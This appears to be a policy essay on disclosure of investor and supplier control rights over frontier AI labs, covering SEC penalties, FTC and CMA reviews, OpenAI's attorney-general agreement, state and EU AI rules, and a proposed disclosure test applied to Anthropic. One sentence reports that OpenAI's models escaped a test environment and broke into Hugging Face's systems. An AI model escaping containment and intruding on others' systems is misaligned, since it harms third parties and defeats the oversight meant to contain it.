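In October 2026 the SEC sued two former executives of Linqto, an online platform that sold more than $430 million of units in investment vehicles holding shares in private companies. The SEC alleged that they misled customers about prices and about compliance with securities law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026). Someone who buys into a lab through such a vehicle is far less likely to see the lab's contracts than an investor who negotiates with it directly.

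### Penalties and the sums at stake

| Who paid | What the SEC had to show | Penalty | Sum at stake | Penalty as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's trust, 2026 | A late report | $1.5 million | $150 million allegedly saved | 1 percent |
| HG Vora, 2024 | A late report | $950,000 | $38.7 million of Ryder shares behind its swaps, at the bid price | 2.5 percent |
| Lyft, 2023 | A missing disclosure | $10 million | $424 million share sale | 2.4 percent |
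| Valeant, 2020 | A misleading statement and carelessness | $45 million | $1.21 billion paid to settle an investors' lawsuit | 3.7 percent |
| Elizabeth Holmes, 2018 | A misleading statement and intent or recklessness | $500,000 | More than $700 million raised | Less than 0.1 percent |

The percentages are only a rough guide because the fourth column measures different things in different rows. Proceeds from a share sale are not the same as profit, and Valeant's investors were suing over more than Philidor. Still, every penalty was less than 4 percent of the sum beside it. The SEC did not obtain proportionately larger penalties when it alleged deliberate fraud, although Holmes lost control of Theranos and later went to prison after a criminal trial.

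Valeant paid its investors about 27 times as much as it paid the SEC, so the main financial threat to a listed lab is probably a shareholder lawsuit. Such a lawsuit would require a fall in the share price. News of the hypothetical lab's veto might not move the price, or might even raise it, because the veto slightly increases the company's expected value.

If publicity would force the lab to give up the veto, hiding the veto is worth about $60 million a year on the earlier figures, more than any penalty in the table. Once the board has voted to postpone a model, the value rises to $600 million. A lab that cared only about money would keep quiet even if it expected the SEC to find out. Executives have more to fear if they might be banned from their jobs or sent to prison, but the SEC can threaten them with those penalties only if there was a false statement, and a late filing seldom leads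 to either.

### What the SEC pursues now

Under its current chairman, Paul Atkins, the SEC has brought fewer cases and concentrated on fraud. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) counts 348 enforcement actions in the year to September 2026, down from 583 two years earlier, while civil penalties fell from $2.1 billion to $343 million. *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026) reports that only 16 of the actions were against listed companies or their subsidiaries, down from 56 the year before, and that the median settlement was $1 million. Half of the 16 involved what companies had told investors.

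Fraud cases can take two years or more to show results, according to an SEC statement reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), so the low count may be partly temporary. WilmerHale adds that the SEC still brings some cases over compliance failures and that its leaders see the past year as a starting point.

Gerald Hodgkins, a lawyer at Covington, argues in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale* that ranking fraud above technical violations breaks with decades of enforcing rules meant to prevent harm. For hidden control, his argument is stronger than the case for ranking fraud first. An investor's veto can affect the public without anyone having lied to a shareholder, and a filing rule may be the only rule the lab has broken.

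SEC enforcement director David Woodcock told Reuters in October that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures, at a time when investors were worried about a possible AI bubble and circular deals (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). EconoTimes quotes him describing the main concern as "accurate disclosures about material information". That would cover a false account of who controls a lab's releases, if the SEC considered the subject material. Woodcock named no company, and nothing in the interview suggests that the agency is looking at safety governance.

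That same month the SEC's enforcement staff published a report on Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that had backed dissident candidates in a 2021 board election. The SEC brought no charges but expressed "serious concerns". According to Morrison Foerster, the report considers when investors who coordinate must report as a group and when investors who press a company lose the right to use the short form. Investors who jointly urged a listed lab to delay a dangerous model could face the same questions, because the ownership rules apply whether investors press for caution or speed.

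### Which cases would reach a hidden veto

The Valeant case is the most useful precedent against a listed lab that advertises its safety board while an investor can overrule it. Valeant told investors something true but left out a relationship that would have changed how they understood it. The SEC could bring a similar case if the lab made the statement while selling shares. It would have to show only carelessness rather than intent, but it would also have to show that the veto was material. That was easier for Valeant's growth figures than it would be for a veto that the lab's lawyers value at 0.01% of the company.

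If the lab said nothing, Lyft would be the better precedent, but only if the investor was an insider under the related-person rule. The investor would qualify, for instance, if one of its executives sat on the lab's board and had a personal interest in the contract.

Cases like those against HG Vora and Musk's trust could be brought against a lab's investor but not the lab itself. They would also require the lab to be publicly listed and the investor to hold enough voting stock, so they could not be brought against Amazon or Google over their stakes in Anthropic.

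For a private lab, the main precedent is the SEC's case against Theranos. If OpenAI or another unlisted company told investors that its safety board had the final say and hid an investor's veto from them, the SEC could sue even if the company had never filed a registration statement. But large investors usually read the main agreements before they invest. If the lab had shown them the veto, it would not have deceived anyone who bought its shares, even if it had told the public something different.

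None of the companies in these cases paid a penalty just for leaving a commercial contract out of its exhibits. If a listed lab wrongly omitted such a contract, the SEC could act without proving intent, but would first have to overcome the ordinary-business argument that SpaceX made in June. A private lab that had no duty to file and made no false statement to its investors would not be liable under any of these precedents.

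## What AI laws, other regulators and courts make public

Officials outside the SEC can demand an investor agreement even when securities law lets a private lab keep it secret. US and UK competition authorities read the contracts behind Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic while both labs were private. Two state attorneys general reviewed OpenAI's restructuring, and Elon Musk's lawsuit made one of the company's early contracts public. California, New York and the European Union also have rules written for frontier labs, and the White House added a voluntary accord in September 2026.

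| Route | Who can demand the terms | Who sees them | Does the duty continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC study | The FTC, by a vote of its commissioners | FTC staff; the public gets an anonymised account | No |
| UK merger review | The competition authority | Its staff; the public gets a decision with deletions | No |
| Attorney-general review | Delaware and California, because a charity controls OpenAI | Mostly the attorneys general; OpenAI's commitments are public | Yes |
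| Lawsuit | The opposing side, through the court | The parties; the public sees what they use in open court | No |
| California and New York AI laws | Nobody routinely; each lab writes its own safety framework | Everyone can read the framework, minus redactions | Yes |
| EU code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | The AI Office; the public gets summaries at most | Yes |
| White House accord | Auditors that the companies hire | Not settled | Voluntary |

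### The FTC's compulsory study

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order a company to answer written questions about its business, its management and its relations with other companies, even if the agency doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies supplied information until that September.

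The orders covered nearly everything an outsider would want to know about control rights. According to the FTC, the companies had to hand over all their partnership agreements, including schedules and side letters. They had to explain any influence over decisions to launch, develop or discontinue products, or to give others access to them, and supply documents prepared for senior managers since January 2022 about exclusivity, privileged access and limits on a partner's business decisions. If one of the three cloud companies had held a veto over postponing a model, FTC staff would almost certainly have received its text.

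The public received far less. The FTC may publish what it collects when that serves the public interest, but it has to protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Its staff therefore combined or anonymised many findings and blacked out others. In one sentence about a partnership that gave the cloud company input, the subject of that input is blacked out, so readers can't tell whether it was, for example, chip design or the release of new models. In a blog post about the study, the FTC quoted an unnamed cloud company that called the information it received a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure".

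According to the FTC, all five commissioners voted to release the study. Two of them, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from the section on how the partnerships might affect competition (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). They thought a quick study of three partnerships could not support predictions about the industry, and they advised readers to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". They voted to publish the rest because Congress, state officials and the public "deserve to understand how these partnerships work". Commissioners from both parties therefore agreed that outsiders should know the terms, at least in outline.

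The study is now badly out of date. The companies had no duty to update their answers after September 2024, and Microsoft and OpenAI have since rewritten their agreement at least twice. The study also left out SoftBank, Nvidia and SpaceX. The FTC could order another study at any time by a vote of its commissioners, and could ask who can block or penalise a delay to a release, but the same confidentiality rules would apply to the answers.

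### What British merger reviews revealed and deleted

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives an investor much less than control of a company. The lowest level it recognises is material influence over the company's policy, meaning its strategy and its conduct in the market. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy, and the highest is legal control. An investor can gain material influence through votes or board seats, but also through a supply contract or loan that makes the company dependent on the investor. This test suits the labs better than the American ownership table, which counts only voting stock.

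| Partnership | Date of decision | Finding on influence | Why the CMA went no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | None reached | Anthropic's UK turnover was £70 million or less, and the two companies' combined share of supply was below 25 percent |
| Google–Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Google had not reached the lowest level |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | A high degree of material influence, but not control | The influence dated from 2019, too long ago to review |

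Google's rights came partly from a side letter that it first signed with Anthropic in October 2022. The letter entitled Google to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) shows that the authority learned of Google's rights only in April 2024, while it was examining Amazon's investment. The published text omits the list of issues and two other rights in the letter, so readers can't tell whether any of them concerned model releases.

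The CMA considered Google's consultation rights at Anthropic unlikely to give it material influence by themselves, partly because other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things. It also found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google in practice. The argument about other investors is reasonable for most commercial decisions but weaker for a delay on safety grounds, because investors who all lose money by waiting would probably give the same advice.

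The companies also influenced what the public could read about Amazon. The CMA's earlier summary of the Amazon decision describes Amazon's right to hear first about any potential change of control at Anthropic, in time to make a counteroffer. The full text, *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), has empty brackets in place of that description. The CMA says it made deletions at the companies' request to protect commercial confidentiality. This right has little to do with safety, but readers know of it only because the earlier summary described it.

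The most revealing of the three decisions is the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it, and that OpenAI alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products. Microsoft then acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019. In September 2024 OpenAI made a new submission about Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs", whose names the CMA redacted, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position.

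The CMA's published decision also leaves out details about Microsoft's consent rights over OpenAI's commercial activities. Both companies initially gave the CMA one account of these rights, but the CMA evidently found that their internal documents did not match it. The decision refers to "numerous instances" without describing what happened in them. One example left in the text is from early 2023, when OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead. The decision also shows that the 2019 and 2021 agreements let Microsoft appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit board. Microsoft never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right.

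The CMA obtained internal documents that outsiders could not see, including some about Altman's dismissal. It concluded that Microsoft was influential in Altman's return but did not drive the events, and that Altman might not have returned without its support. This is better evidence than press accounts alone, although readers cannot check much of it because of deletions from the published text.

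These findings came too late for the CMA to act on. It has four months to refer a completed deal for a full investigation, counted from the deal or from when the important facts become known. In 2019 it saw no reason to investigate because OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. When Microsoft told it about the January 2023 investment, it decided that Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019 and that nothing had changed. It could therefore step in only if that influence had since grown into control. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) dates the first request for comments to December 8, 2023, and the formal launch to March 4, 2025, one day before the decision. The companies then had no continuing duty to report changes, and British law generally lets companies choose whether to notify the CMA of a new deal.

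### OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have longer-lasting influence over OpenAI through the commitments they obtained in its 2025 restructuring. The California Attorney General (2025) published the full six-page agreement, so anyone can read the commitments to give the nonprofit's safety committee power over releases.

The OpenAI Foundation must also give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a weakening of the Foundation's own rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available twice a year. The attorney general can hire experts to review a transaction that needs notice,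 and the Foundation pays their reasonable costs. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a broader duty to give notice of significant governance changes, with no stated notice period.

Most of this information goes only to the attorneys general. The public gets a report at least once a year on OpenAI's progress toward its mission, but the agreement does not specify what the report must contain. The agreement does not mention any rights held by Microsoft, SoftBank or any other outside investor.

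OpenAI might still have to tell California's attorney general about an investor's veto. It must give advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority, and it must promptly hand over the contract that gives the committee a right to approve the company's safety decisions, along with any material amendment. A veto that let an investor overrule the committee would reduce the committee's authority, so OpenAI should have to give notice of it in advance. But the duty to give notice doesn't clearly cover other contracts that undermine the committee without changing its formal authority. For example, a contract might let a partner release a model that the committee has stopped OpenAI from releasing, or require a large payment whenever the committee halts a launch.

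Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring, reviewed in September 2026 how the agreements were working. It found that OpenAI had not published the contract that defines which decisions count as "safety and security", or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. In July 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The committee exists to prevent incidents of this kind, but the group could not establish what the committee knew before the disclosure.

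The group proposed eight subjects for OpenAI's first annual report, including how the committee had used its powers and whether those powers would survive a public offering. None of the eight covers outside investors' contractual rights. Since a group that follows these agreements so closely did not ask for those rights to be disclosed, OpenAI probably won't disclose them voluntarily.

Other labs can avoid this kind of supervision because no charity controls them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a comparable purpose, but California has no similar published agreement with Anthropic.

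### What the Musk lawsuit brought out

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Courts often let companies keep this material confidential at first. But evidence used at trial normally becomes public, and federal courts in California require compelling reasons to seal it.

Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI and Microsoft over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. The case made public the 2019 agreement, which neither the FTC nor the CMA had published, and the testimony about missed safety reviews.

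Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, gave the most useful testimony about the company's current governance. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he said the committee had formally requested a delay "two times". On many other occasions, the committee asked for more information before finishing its review, which also delayed the model. Kolter reported no pushback when the committee used its authority.

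This is the best public evidence that the committee's power works in practice. It also suggests that no investor blocked those two delays. But Kolter did not sit on the commercial company's board, and an investor unhappy about a delay might have complained to Altman instead. The published account does not name the models or give the length of the delays or the reasons for them, so readers cannot tell whether the committee has ever stopped a release that mattered much to a partner.

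Litigation is an unreliable way to learn about investors' rights. The 2019 contract became public about seven years after the companies signed it, when they had already replaced it more than once. Few people have both a legal claim against a lab and the money to pursue it through a trial. A settlement could also have kept most of the evidence private. The lawyers chose exhibits to win their case, so a clause about withdrawing models or suspending computing could have stayed out of the record because neither side needed it.

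### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, addresses safety decisions more directly. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They apply whether or not the company is publicly traded.

Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and how its internal governance ensures that it follows the framework. It must publish any material change to the framework, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. Reports of serious safety incidents and summaries of risks from internal use go to the state's emergency services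 office, which does not ordinarily make them public.

The law does not require a lab to publish its investment agreements, name its investors or list who can overrule its safety staff. Labs also have considerable freedom in writing their frameworks. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, partly because it largely leaves out models used only internally. The group doubts that OpenAI is committed to the promises missing from the newer document. A more charitable explanation is that lawyers kept the legally enforceable document short. Either way, OpenAI could choose which promises it could be penalized for breaking.

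SB 53 could still apply to a hidden veto, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Suppose the invented lab's framework describes its safety board as having the final say on releases, but an investor can overrule the board. The attorney general could argue that the framework is misleading without showing that a shareholder would care about the veto or that anyone lost money. SB 53 also requires the lab to describe its governance, so the lab could not stay silent on the subject as it could under Rule 10b-5.

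A cautious lab could reduce this risk by describing its governance vaguely. It might write that "senior leadership" considers the safety board's advice, which would be true even if an investor had the last word. The law also excuses statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, while keeping the veto in the earlier example was worth about $60 million a year to the company.

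An employee might report the veto instead. SB 53 protects staff responsible for critical safety risks when they tell the authorities about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It does not give them a general right to publish the contract, which they may never have seen.

Compute conditions are even less likely to become public this way. A lab can accurately describe who decides on a release without mentioning that a delay could cost it Google's next payment. The description would be misleading only if the lab also claimed that commercial considerations played no part.

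### New York's list of owners

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 after amendments agreed between lawmakers and Governor Kathy Hochul. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and will require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

The amended act also appears to require large developers, at least while they are private, to file a statement with that office identifying their principal owners. SB 53 has no such requirement. For a private lab, the statement could fill part of the gap left by Form D, which does not have to name investors.

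But an ownership filing under the act would not show what a lab's owners can do. Naming Microsoft as an owner of OpenAI would add nothing to what the public already knows, and it would not show whether Microsoft must respect a decision to halt a release. A supplier with no shares would not appear in the filing at all, even if it could withdraw the lab's chips. The act therefore does not directly cover an investor's veto or a compute condition, though the new office would at least know which investors to ask about.

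### The EU code's question about outside influence

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety chapter comes closer than either state law to requiring disclosure of an investor's veto. A company must set out who is responsible for managing severe risks at each level of the organisation. It must also state whether, and by what process, input from outside actors influences decisions to develop, release or use a model. The code gives governments as an example of outside actors, but the term fits an investor that can block a postponement at least as well. A signatory that answered fully would have to describe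 the veto. It could more easily leave out a minimum payment or a revenue target, because neither is clearly "input" into a decision.

The company gives its answer to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It has to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Office can demand further information but must protect trade secrets. European officials could therefore learn of an investor's veto without the people exposed to the model finding out.

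### The White House accord and its auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, relies on auditors instead of published frameworks. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and it is unclear from the reported terms whether the auditors' reports will be public.

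The standards will determine whether auditors examine investors' rights. An auditor could confirm that a lab has a safety team, a written procedure and a record of each decision without opening an investment agreement. If the standards require auditors to check whether a decision to postpone a model is final, auditors would need to read every contract that lets someone else overturn or penalise it. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six companies, so auditors would have to look for those investors' rights in the labs' copies of the contracts.

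## Which terms the public needs to know

The rules that California, New York and the EU have written for frontier labs contain no list of investor terms that a lab must publish. The test proposed here is one way to draw up such a list. No regulator uses it, although several of its parts come from existing law. It asks four questions about each control right:

1. Could the right change a safety decision?
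2. How likely is it to do so?
3. How severe would the resulting harm be, and could anyone reverse it?
4. Would people who did not know about the right misjudge the lab's safety promises?

Probability and severity come from *Basic*, in which the Supreme Court weighed an uncertain event's likelihood against its magnitude. Unlike *Basic*, this test counts harm to everyone, not just to the company. Reversibility comes from the EU's sustainability reporting standards, and the fourth question adapts the rule against half-truths.

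The first question has no equivalent in securities law. It is about the lab's decision rather than the reader's, so nobody has to guess what a reasonable member of the public would want to know.

### How the test works

A lab could answer the first question by checking each contract against three standard decisions: postponing its main model by six months, withdrawing a released model within a day, and giving outside testers a model before any partner receives it. For each decision, the lab would list everyone with a right to block it, delay it, charge for it or go ahead despite it. The test would exclude any right that affects none of the three. It would probably exclude Amazon's and Google's joint veto over changes to their class of Anthropic shares, because the veto has no clear connection to any model.

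The public may need to know a contract term at one lab but not at another with an identical contract. An investor's veto over new debt would matter little at Anthropic, which, Zinner reports, estimates that it kept about $117 billion after fees from its November share sales. At a lab that needed a loan to get through a six-month delay, the same veto would let the investor end the delay.

The second question is how likely a right is to change a decision, which is more likely than someone using it. AI Lab Watch, which published the essay doubting the power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, pointed out that stockholders might restrain the trustees merely by being able to overrule them. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried made a similar prediction in June, before Anthropic changed its structure. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him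 as expecting trustees to "back off" from plans that investors really disliked. AI Lab Watch saw this as a danger and Fried saw it as an advantage, but they agree that the right can influence trustees without being used.

The difference can be large. The earlier invented example assumed a 10 percent chance that the lab would want a postponement and a 20 percent chance that the investor would then veto it. If there is a further 30 percent chance that the directors would drop the postponement to avoid a fight, the chance that the right changes the decision rises from 2 percent to 5 percent, and outsiders' expected loss from $2 billion to $5 billion.

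But these calculations can't settle what a lab should publish. A $2 trillion disaster is so large that even a right with a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping the postponement would cost outsiders an expected $10 million. If publication depended on a dollar threshold, the list would fill with trivial rights and lawyers would argue over the size of a hypothetical disaster. The test therefore uses the first question to exclude rights and the other three to decide how much to disclose about the rest.

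A lab should tell a regulator, in confidence, about any investor right that could change a safety decision. It should also tell the public if directors would realistically consider the right when a mistake could cause severe or irreversible harm, or if the lab's safety promises would mislead people who did not know about the right. The lab should publish the full text when the right's effect depends on the exact wording, and a summary when a few facts are enough.

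Rights that speed up a model's release are more important than rights that delay it, because a lab can reverse a delay by releasing the model later.

A summary of a control right would have to state who holds it, which decision it affects, what triggers it, what the holder can then do, any exception for safety, and the date it ends. It should also cover the holder's other dealings with the lab, because advance notice of a new restriction on Claude is worth more to a cloud company that sells Claude and competes with it than to a pension fund.

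### The results for each kind of term

| Term or event | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Power to appoint and remove directors | Publish the text | Directors can overrule executives on a release, and these terms contain few trade secrets |
| Veto that could stop a safety decision | Publish the text, with any list of matters it covers | The scope depends on the exact wording |
| Vote needed to overrule or abolish a safety body | Publish the text, with percentages | The percentage can decide whether the body is independent |
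| Observer seat, consultation or notice | Publish a summary | The holder can argue but not decide, so the subjects and notice period are enough |
| Right to release a model, or to get it first or at the same time | Publish the text of the trigger and any safety exception | A few words can decide whether a halt binds the partner |
| Access to weights and technical methods | Publish a summary | People need to know whether a partner has a copy, but storage details would help thieves |
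| Funding that depends on milestones | Publish a summary | The money at risk and the effect of a delay matter more than the exact target |
| Minimum spending | Publish a summary | The amount due soon and the ways out show how much a delay would hurt |
| Right to suspend or end computing, or to declare a default | Publish the text of the trigger and notice period | A vague trigger gives the supplier more power than a precise one |
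| Prices and discounts | File confidentially with a regulator | Rivals could exploit them, and they rarely show who can change a decision |
| Holder uses or waives a right that affects a safety decision | Publish a summary | The text alone does not show how the right works in practice |
| Holder threatens to use such a right | File confidentially with a regulator; publish a summary if the lab changes its decision | Publishing every threat could discourage honest warnings |

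The table lists the text of release rights among the terms to publish because companies can write an accurate summary that omits the decisive point. For example, when OpenAI and Microsoft announced the "appropriate safety guardrails" on Microsoft's licence, they did not say whether a halt by OpenAI binds Microsoft.

The test also covers rights that favour caution. If a partner must approve a risky release, people who don't know this will trust the lab too little. If only the embarrassing terms had to be public, labs would also have a reason to avoid written agreements with partners, including useful ones.

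### Revenue targets, prices and security details

Milestone funding is the hardest case for the table, because without the target nobody outside the lab can tell whether a delay would put the money at risk. Google's funding of Anthropic suggests a way around this. In the earlier six-month example, which used Anthropic's figures, the lab took in $76 billion over the year if it released its model on time and $68 billion if it postponed. Postponing would endanger the funding only if the target, which Anthropic blacked out, lies between those two figures. The lab would meet a lower target and miss a higher one whether or not it postponed.

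Readers need to know whether a six-month postponement would make the lab miss the target, which the lab can answer from its own forecast. They don't need to know the target itself. The summary should also state how much money the investor could withhold if the lab missed the target, and whether the lab would lose that money or only get it later.

If the lab answered yes, anyone who could guess its forecast would still know the target to within about $8 billion. That is much less useful to others than the exact figure and deadline, which a large customer could use to hold out for a discount in the last weeks of the period. Managers might also pick a convenient forecast, so a regulator should have the real target and compare the lab's answer with later results.

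Spending commitments raise a similar problem. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion in commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Directors considering a six-month postponement would compare the company's cash with that $70.7 billion, so a summary that gave only the total would greatly exaggerate the pressure on them.

Prices can normally stay confidential, but a price that changes when something goes wrong works as a penalty. The higher interest rate on Broadcom's notes during a breach should therefore be disclosed with the default terms, and Anthropic has published it.

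Contracts that give a partner access to a model's weights need a different compromise. They might specify where the partner stores its copy, which employees can open it and how the two companies detect a break-in. Publishing those details could help someone steal the model, which is one of the harms that safety rules are meant to prevent. But the lab could publish a sentence stating the partner's duty to stop offering a model when the lab halts it, since this reveals no security details, and send the rest of the contract to a regulator.

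Labs would be tempted to use the security exception to withhold ordinary commercial terms. A regulator could limit this by asking whether publishing a term would help someone get into a building or a computer system. Most terms on launch dates, notice periods and who may overrule whom would not help anyone do that.

### Events as well as terms

A contract does not always show who will win a dispute. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors said they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever overrode them in 2022 by giving the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Fried and Idan Reiter, whose paper Gioino describes, use the case to warn companies against giving such directors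 so much power. The case should also worry anyone who judges a safety body by its founding documents, because a reader of the 2000 terms would have expected the directors to win.

A control right is not by itself evidence that its holder has pressured a lab. Zinner warns that Anthropic's suppliers may never have used their rights to influence the company. Outsiders can't tell from the contracts alone whether they have.

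A lab should report when an investor or supplier uses a right to block, delay or penalise a safety decision, and when it waives such a right. Waivers matter because the holder may have received something in return. A short notice could have shown whether Amazon waived the conditions on the last $35 billion of its investment in OpenAI and, if so, what OpenAI gave up in return.

An investor's leverage can change without any dispute. In November, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares, which counted towards funding it had already promised on conditions. That halved the amount Google could still withhold, to $10 billion. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and it also reduced the amount it could withhold by paying $2.5 billion early. Both purchases left Anthropic a little freer to postpone a model, and a summary of investors'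 leverage written in October would have been wrong by December.

Threats are harder to define. A workable definition would cover a statement in which someone with authority to use a right links it to a particular safety decision. It would exclude a supplier's engineer saying that a model isn't ready. Musk's remark that SpaceX could reclaim its chips if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity would be borderline, because he did not refer to a particular model or decision.

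Publishing every threat immediately might discourage investors from raising concerns in writing, including concerns that a model is dangerous. It could also let a lab embarrass an investor by calling an ordinary disagreement a threat. For these reasons, threats in the table go to a regulator first and become public only if the lab changes its decision. The lab might deny that the threat was the reason, so the published summary should give the order of events and let readers judge whether it was.

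Timing matters more for disclosing events than for disclosing terms. A notice that an investor blocked a lab from postponing a release is of little use once the model is out. A lab should also report regularly, for instance once a quarter, even when no investor has used a right, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a right went unused or its use went unreported. Lying in such a report would also be riskier for a lab than saying nothing, since the law punishes false statements more readily.

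### Filling in the table for Anthropic

Anthropic is the best lab for trying out the table because it has published the most, much of it recently. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had given the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement, and the public version followed 147 days later. In the meantime, outsiders had to guess at what the SEC's staff could read in the draft. The financial data company PitchBook (2026) listed founder control and the Trust's status among the "binary unknowns" that the filing would resolve. Amazon did not disclose its percentage stake. Fortune (2026) reported outside estimates in the mid-to-high teens, and the final prospectus put the stake at 14.6 percent. The Information reported the plan for the founders' voting control before the public filing, but had to rely on unnamed people familiar with it.

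By December the record looked like this:

| Term or event | What the public has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing directors | The charter, trust agreement and stockholders' agreement | Nothing obvious |
| Vetoes | The investors' rights agreement | Possibly the old list of matters that needed either the investors' director or 61 percent of the board |
| Overruling the Trust | The trust and founder agreements | Nothing obvious |
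| Observers, consultation and notice | The Trust's notice of model transfers; Google's right to advise on significant business issues | Which issues, and whether Google's right survived the listing |
| Release and parity | **Empty** | Whether any partner must get models first or at the same time |
| Access to weights and methods | **Empty** | Whether any partner controls a copy, and whether it must respect a halt |
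| Milestone funding | The amounts and types of condition for Google, Amazon and AMD | Whether a six-month postponement would miss a target |
| Minimum spending | Totals for the main suppliers, and the sum due within a year | How much each supplier is due in that year |
| Suspension, termination and default | SpaceX's notice period, Broadcom's higher interest rate and Anthropic's limited exits from its cloud contracts | When the cloud companies can suspend service, and whether SpaceX can reclaim chips over a model's conduct |
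| Prices | SpaceX's monthly fee; Anthropic blacked out others | Nothing the public needs |
| Use, waiver or threat | **Empty** | Whether any holder has used, waived or threatened to use a right over a safety decision |

"Empty" means that published accounts of the filing report no such terms. The right may still exist, and Anthropic may even have disclosed it. The exhibits leave out the cloud contracts that would probably contain such terms, but the prospectus runs to more than 330 pages before the financial statements, and a sentence in it may answer one of these points. If so, the difficulty of finding that sentence is a reason to put the answers in one table.

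Anthropic told investors that it sells jointly with the cloud companies, contracts directly with the customers and pays each cloud company a fee, according to Rijo. Direct contracts should make it easier for Anthropic to restrict customers who misuse Claude, but they don't establish who controls the copies of the model on the cloud companies' machines, or whether Anthropic could switch off those copies over a partner's objection.

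Anthropic would now pass most of the test on governance, because a reader can see who appoints the directors and who can overrule the Trust. The gaps are greater where its partners sell or run the model. Anthropic could fill some of them in a few lines by stating whether Amazon, Google or Microsoft has a right to each new Claude model on its release date, and whether each must stop offering a model when Anthropic withdraws it.

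In Anthropic's first public filing, the total for compute commitments read "more than $" followed by an empty space, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. An amendment a week later gave the figure as $895.4 billion. Investors needed that number to value the shares, but they have much less reason to ask for the information that is still missing.

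### Where other authors draw the line

Earlier proposals focused on Anthropic's Trust. AI Lab Watch asked the company to publish the whole trust agreement, or at least the rules for changing the Trust's powers. It also wanted Anthropic to announce any changes and to state whether and when the Trust had elected directors. In October 2026, loops asked Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a related voting agreement, arguing that a company whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity should let the public see who controls it. Although a delay of a month or two seemed tolerable, loops wanted the documents immediately, without waiting for the share offering.

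Both proposals cover the documents that determine who governs the company and leave out its commercial contracts. The test also covers some commercial contracts, because a partner with a licence might be able to sell a model that the Trust's directors had voted to hold back. In that case, readers who knew everything about the Trust but not the licence would wrongly conclude that the model could not reach the public.

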